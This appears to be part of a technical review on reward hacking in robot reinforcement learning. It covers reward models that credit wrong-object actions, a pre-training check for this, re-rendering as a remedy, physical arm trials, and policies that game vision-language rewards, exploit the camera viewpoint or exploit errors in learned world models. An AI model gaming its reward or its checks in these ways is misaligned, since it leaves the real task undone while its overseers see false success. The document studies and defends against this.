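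Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's 512 executions, so it usually scored a success above a failure. But its AUROC for distinguishing successes from wrong-object failures was only 0.539, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The two figures are compatible because AUROC is an average over pairs. Every pair of a success and a failure contains either a wrong-object failure or some other failure, so

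A(all failures) = λ × A(wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × A(other failures)

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. There were 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, which makes λ 0.17. Robometer's AUROC against the other failures was 0.914, and 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 gives the overall 0.850. If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

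Luo and colleagues saw a similar result with a second starting policy, which had already been trained against both reward models. Over 20,992 executions from that policy and the versions trained from it, the AUROC was 0.813 overall but 0.372 for distinguishing successes from wrong-object failures. Of the 16 executions that Robometer scored highest, 13 had opened the wrong drawer.

They also rescored stored executions with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all the scores fell to about 0.01, so Robometer responds to the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", executions that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top one averaged 0.60. RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer higher, but by a smaller margin. Subtracting the score for the wrong instruction from the score for the right one made the ranking worse.

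Robometer's training includes videos paired with the wrong instruction, but Liang and colleagues draw those pairs from different tasks across the whole data set. Many of these videos probably show a different scene or action from the one the instruction describes, so the model can reject them without working out which of several similar objects the instruction means. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

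### Why successes and wrong-object failures grew together

Their explanation starts from training with a KL penalty. Let π₀(τ) be the probability of an execution τ under the starting policy and π(τ) its probability after training. The aim is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the two. Shifting a little probability onto τ gains r(τ) per unit of probability and costs β(log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) + 1). At the optimum, shifting probability from one execution to another can't help, so r(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) must be the same for every execution. Solving for π(τ) gives

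π(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore multiplies each execution's initial probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. A higher 1/β means stronger optimisation.

On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-object failures. It averaged 0.32 over all executions, so the other failures must have averaged about 0.18. With 1/β = 2, the formula gives these results.

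| Outcome | Initial share | Reward | exp(2 × reward) | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 29.7% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47.3% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more frequent, and other failures less frequent, although successes score slightly higher than wrong-object failures. For a small amount of optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average reward is above the average over all executions. The average reward is 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all executions.

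Stopping early would only limit the problem. In this calculation, wrong-object failures keep growing until 1/β reaches about 8.8, when they make up 37% of executions. Beyond that point, the small advantage of successes starts to reduce them.

The table treats each outcome's reward as constant, but some of the other failures score well above 0.18 and would also become more common. Luo and colleagues instead reweighted all 512 executions individually and chose β to match the rise in Robometer's score during training. They predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula can only redistribute probability among executions the starting policy already produces, whereas real training also creates new behaviour.

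The formula fits better in a simpler setting, where the diffusion network stayed fixed and training only chose among 24 noise sequences to feed it. Across 26 combinations of task, reward and training run, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. In some cases with stronger optimisation, wrong-object failures received the highest scores. In one of these, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 and successes fell from 12 to 4, which an engineer watching the success rate would have noticed.

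The starting policy matters as much as the reward model. Given the average scores in the table, wrong-object failures score above the overall average only if other failures make up more than about 6% of executions. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time might therefore train safely on the same reward.

### A check before training

The formula needs only the starting policy's executions, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a check that engineers can run before any training:

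1. Run the starting policy once on the test conditions.
2. Label each execution as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score each execution with the candidate reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the executions they compete with.

The check took 120 to 512 executions in the studies, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can supply the labels, and on a physical robot, a person can label the videos.

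The word "compete" in step 4 matters for their second task, in which the arm has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone. The decoy is either blue or nearly the same red. The starting policy mostly picks a cube by position rather than colour, so it usually stacks the other cube if the two are swapped. Wrong-object stacks therefore replace correct ones or are replaced by them, and the relevant comparison is between those two outcomes. In the drawer task, extra wrong-object failures can replace executions of any kind, so the comparison is with the overall average.

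The table gives all nine results. The last column is the change in wrong-object failures minus the change under the true reward, in percentage points.

| Task and reward | Average score of wrong-object failures | Compared with | Predicted to grow? | Wrong-object failures | Excess over true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes (after training) | 14% to 25% | +9.2 ± 3.8 |
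| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% to 26% | +9.7 ± 3.5 |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% to 25% | +9.2 ± 3.6 |
| Drawer, Robometer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes (after training) | 17% to 20% | +5.3 ± 2.8 |
| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% to 16% | 0.0 ± 2.9 |
| Stacking, decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% to 69% | +68.8 ± 8.1 |
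| Stacking, decoy in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% to 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, second position, both decoy colours | about 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% to 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, second position, repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% to 0% | 0.0 |

All nine predictions were correct, and seven were made before training. The stacking results are the most striking because the two placements used the same reward model, starting policy and near-red decoy, and differed only in the cubes' positions. Robometer scored stacks from the second position higher. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% when the decoy was there. When the correct cube was there instead, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose to 88%.

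### What the check can miss

The choice of comparison in step 4 affects whether the rule approves a reward model. If Luo and colleagues had compared wrong-object stacks with the average over all stacking executions, as they did on the drawer task, they would have rejected Robometer for the two placements where it was harmless. If they had compared wrong-object failures only with successes on the drawer task, they would have approved Robometer and its published recipe, both of which made the problem worse. An engineer therefore has to study how the starting policy chooses between objects before applying the rule. Comparing with the overall average is more cautious here, because in these nine cases it would have raised false alarms but missed no harmful cases.

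The check also covers only failures that someone has named in advance. The drawer labels don't record whether the arm scrapes the cabinet or slams the drawer, so an execution that does either can count as a success. A rare failure may not appear in the executions checked. If it occurs once in 10,000 executions, there is a 95% chance that 512 executions contain none.

Average scores can be misleading under strong optimisation, when the highest scores matter most. A type of failure with a low average score but a few very high-scoring examples could pass the check and still dominate the policy's behaviour later in training. Repeating the check on executions from partly trained policies would help, but it would require more labels.

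The seven advance predictions are good evidence for the rule, but they come from two simulated tasks and one kind of policy. They also share starting policies and executions, so they are not independent tests.

### Putting the other objects back

If a reward model gives credit for moving the wrong object, one remedy is to keep that movement out of the images it scores. Luo and colleagues do this in simulation. After each attempt, they restore the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, return every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and re-render the frame. The robot and the named objects keep the positions they had in that frame. Robometer then scores the new frames with the same instruction.

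After re-rendering, an arm that opens the upper drawer appears to move through the air while every drawer stays in its original position. The average score for wrong-object failures on the drawer task falls from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes hardly changes, from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 ± 4.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 ± 3.7, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking placement where Robometer had failed, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong-object stacks disappeared. The method needs no outcome labels or changes to the reward model.

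In a further experiment, drawing the frames again without moving the objects back did not help, so the benefit doesn't come from the second rendering. Another experiment tried a simpler remedy, giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. This worked badly on the drawer task, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes also nudged another drawer. After training with that rule, the arm succeeded in only 25 of 512 executions.

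Re-rendering removes the credit for disturbing other objects but adds no penalty. If the arm knocked over a glass while opening the right drawer, the software would put the glass back in the images Robometer scores. Detecting the knocked-over glass would require a separate measurement. The method also requires a simulator that records the position of every object, and an instruction that names everything the robot is meant to move.

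### Trials on a Franka arm

Luo and colleagues built a full-scale copy of the drawer scene and ran their policies on a physical Franka Research 3 arm without further training. They tested the starting policy, three policies trained on Robometer and three trained on true completion. Each round of trials included one policy of each kind in random order, and the researchers chose the main comparison before the first trial. They later tested three policies trained on the re-rendered reward. Each row of the table shows the results of 120 trials.

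| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on re-rendered Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The Robometer policies' wrong-object failure rate was 14.2 percentage points higher than the control policies' (95% interval 4.2 to 25.0) and 15.8 points higher than the starting policy's (6.6 to 25.8). Each Robometer policy opened the wrong drawer in at least 9 of its 40 trials, while no control policy did so in more than 5. The gap between the Robometer and re-rendered policies was 13.3 ± 10.0 points, but their trials took place at different times, so changes in the set-up could have contributed.

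The rise in success on the physical arm is less certain. For the Robometer policies it was 6.7 points, with an interval from −2.5 to 15.9, which includes zero. The trials therefore establish that the unwanted behaviour transfers from simulation to this robot, but not that success on the robot improved.

They also ran Robometer on videos of the starting policy's physical trials. Wrong-object failures scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have rejected the reward from real camera images as well. But all the training took place in simulation, with one robot and one physical task. In an earlier test with the second starting policy, wrong-object failures also rose, from 22.5% to 37.5%, but with only 40 trials per policy the difference could easily be chance.

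Liang and colleagues trained a physical robot arm with two reward models, RoboReward and Robometer. RoboReward's false successes reinforced handling the wrong object, but the robot's success rate still rose from 20% to 55%. With Robometer it reached 85%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference between the two reward models could be chance (p = 0.08). As on the drawer task, an engineer who saw only the rising success rate would have had little reason to suspect a problem with the reward.

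### Policies that appear to succeed

Wrong-object failures are hard to notice because the robot does something sensible. Other policies game visual rewards without moving any object usefully. The nut-assembly policy in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* failed because its reward model often output a success label before the nut was in place, and the policy learned to produce more of these false successes.

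Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, trained policies on 40 tasks, six of them on a physical robot. Each policy started with random movements and received no reward except a visual model's scores. The researchers compared perceived success, the highest progress the model reported, with true success. High perceived success with low true success indicates gaming. If both are low, the model has correctly given the failing robot low scores, but those scores haven't provided enough guidance for it to improve.

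Policies trained on rewards from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro failed mostly by gaming those rewards. The reward models sometimes treated a hidden object as lifted, or a gripper close to an object as grasping it, and training made such situations more common. Policies succeeded at least 50% of the time on seven tasks with GPT-5's rewards and on five with Gemini's. Both reward models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

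Schroeder and colleagues trained their own model to describe what has changed since the last frame before it scores progress. It reached 50% success on 24 tasks, and its failures were more often due to weak guidance. They reviewed 100 executions by hand and assigned each failure a main cause. The main cause was a reward model detecting a success that hadn't happened in 9% of failures with their model, 42% with GPT-5 and 38% with Gemini. These percentages come from a small sample spread over several models, and each physical task had only one training run.

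Their other experiments suggest that a reward model is harder to game when its training data includes simulated failures that contain real mistakes. When they removed these failures and kept only successful videos with some segments reversed, gaming increased substantially. Reversed videos show progress being undone, but not an arm hovering beside a handle without pulling it. Removing the written descriptions mainly made the rewards flatter and noisier, so more policies failed to learn.

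A policy can exploit the camera's viewpoint. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes the 2017 case in which the gripper only appeared to grasp to the evaluators' single viewpoint. In a 2025 student project at Stanford, a simulated arm trained on a vision-language model's scores ended up along the camera's line of sight in 80% of cases. Randomising the camera angle prevented most of these cases.

### Errors in learned world models

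A policy can also exploit errors in a learned world model, a network that predicts what a robot's cameras will show after a given sequence of actions. Engineers use the world model as a simulator so that the policy can practise in generated video without wearing out a real robot. If the video wrongly shows the robot succeeding, the reward model may score the video correctly even though the real robot would have failed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* treats this kind of exploitation as the counterpart of reward gaming.

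*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which the world model generated video of a successful grasp but the real robot missed the object. Such errors build up because the model predicts each new stretch of video from its own earlier output. They also become more likely as training moves the policy away from the actions in the model's training data. If a false success earns a reward, training makes the policy more likely to repeat the actions that produced it.

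They use three countermeasures. The model receives the true first frame as input throughout, which limits drift. Some practice runs start close to the difficult moment, such as just before a grasp, so errors have less time to accumulate. They also collect new executions from the partly trained policy and use them to update the world model. On four sets of simulated tasks, average success rose from 40.5% to 69.5%, compared with 50.9% for an earlier method that used its world model without these countermeasures. The two methods also used different video networks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the countermeasures alone, and neither figure measures how often the policies exploited an error.

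The damage can grow from one round of training to the next. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, reproduced a method in which a policy learns partly by imitating its own attempts that look successful in video generated by a world model. On a simulated task of rotating an object, the policy's success rate fell from 59% to 46% after one round and to 14% after two. In a different task, emptying a small bin into a larger one, the world model showed the robot lifting and pouring, but when they replayed the same actions in an ordinary simulator, the small bin never left the table. They suggest that the world model had learned from expert recordings to predict success whatever the robot did.

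This replay directly tests for world-model errors by comparing the predicted and actual results of the same actions. Chen and colleagues applied it to six world models trained on expert recordings. All six followed the robot's actions less accurately when those actions differed from the expert's. In their revised training method, they discard generated executions that show too little progress, then check whether the arm's movement in the remaining videos matches the commands it received. This check can reject a convincing video of a success that the commands wouldn't have produced.

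Another approach subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the world model is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) reports that with a penalty weight of 0.5 or less, policies earned high rewards in the world model but failed badly under the real dynamics. With a weight of 1.0, they improved in both. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeats the set-up with a four-legged robot in simulation. A stronger penalty again narrowed the gap between predicted and actual reward, but it also lowered the reward the policy earned in the world model. The penalty does not protect against a false success that the model predicts confidently.
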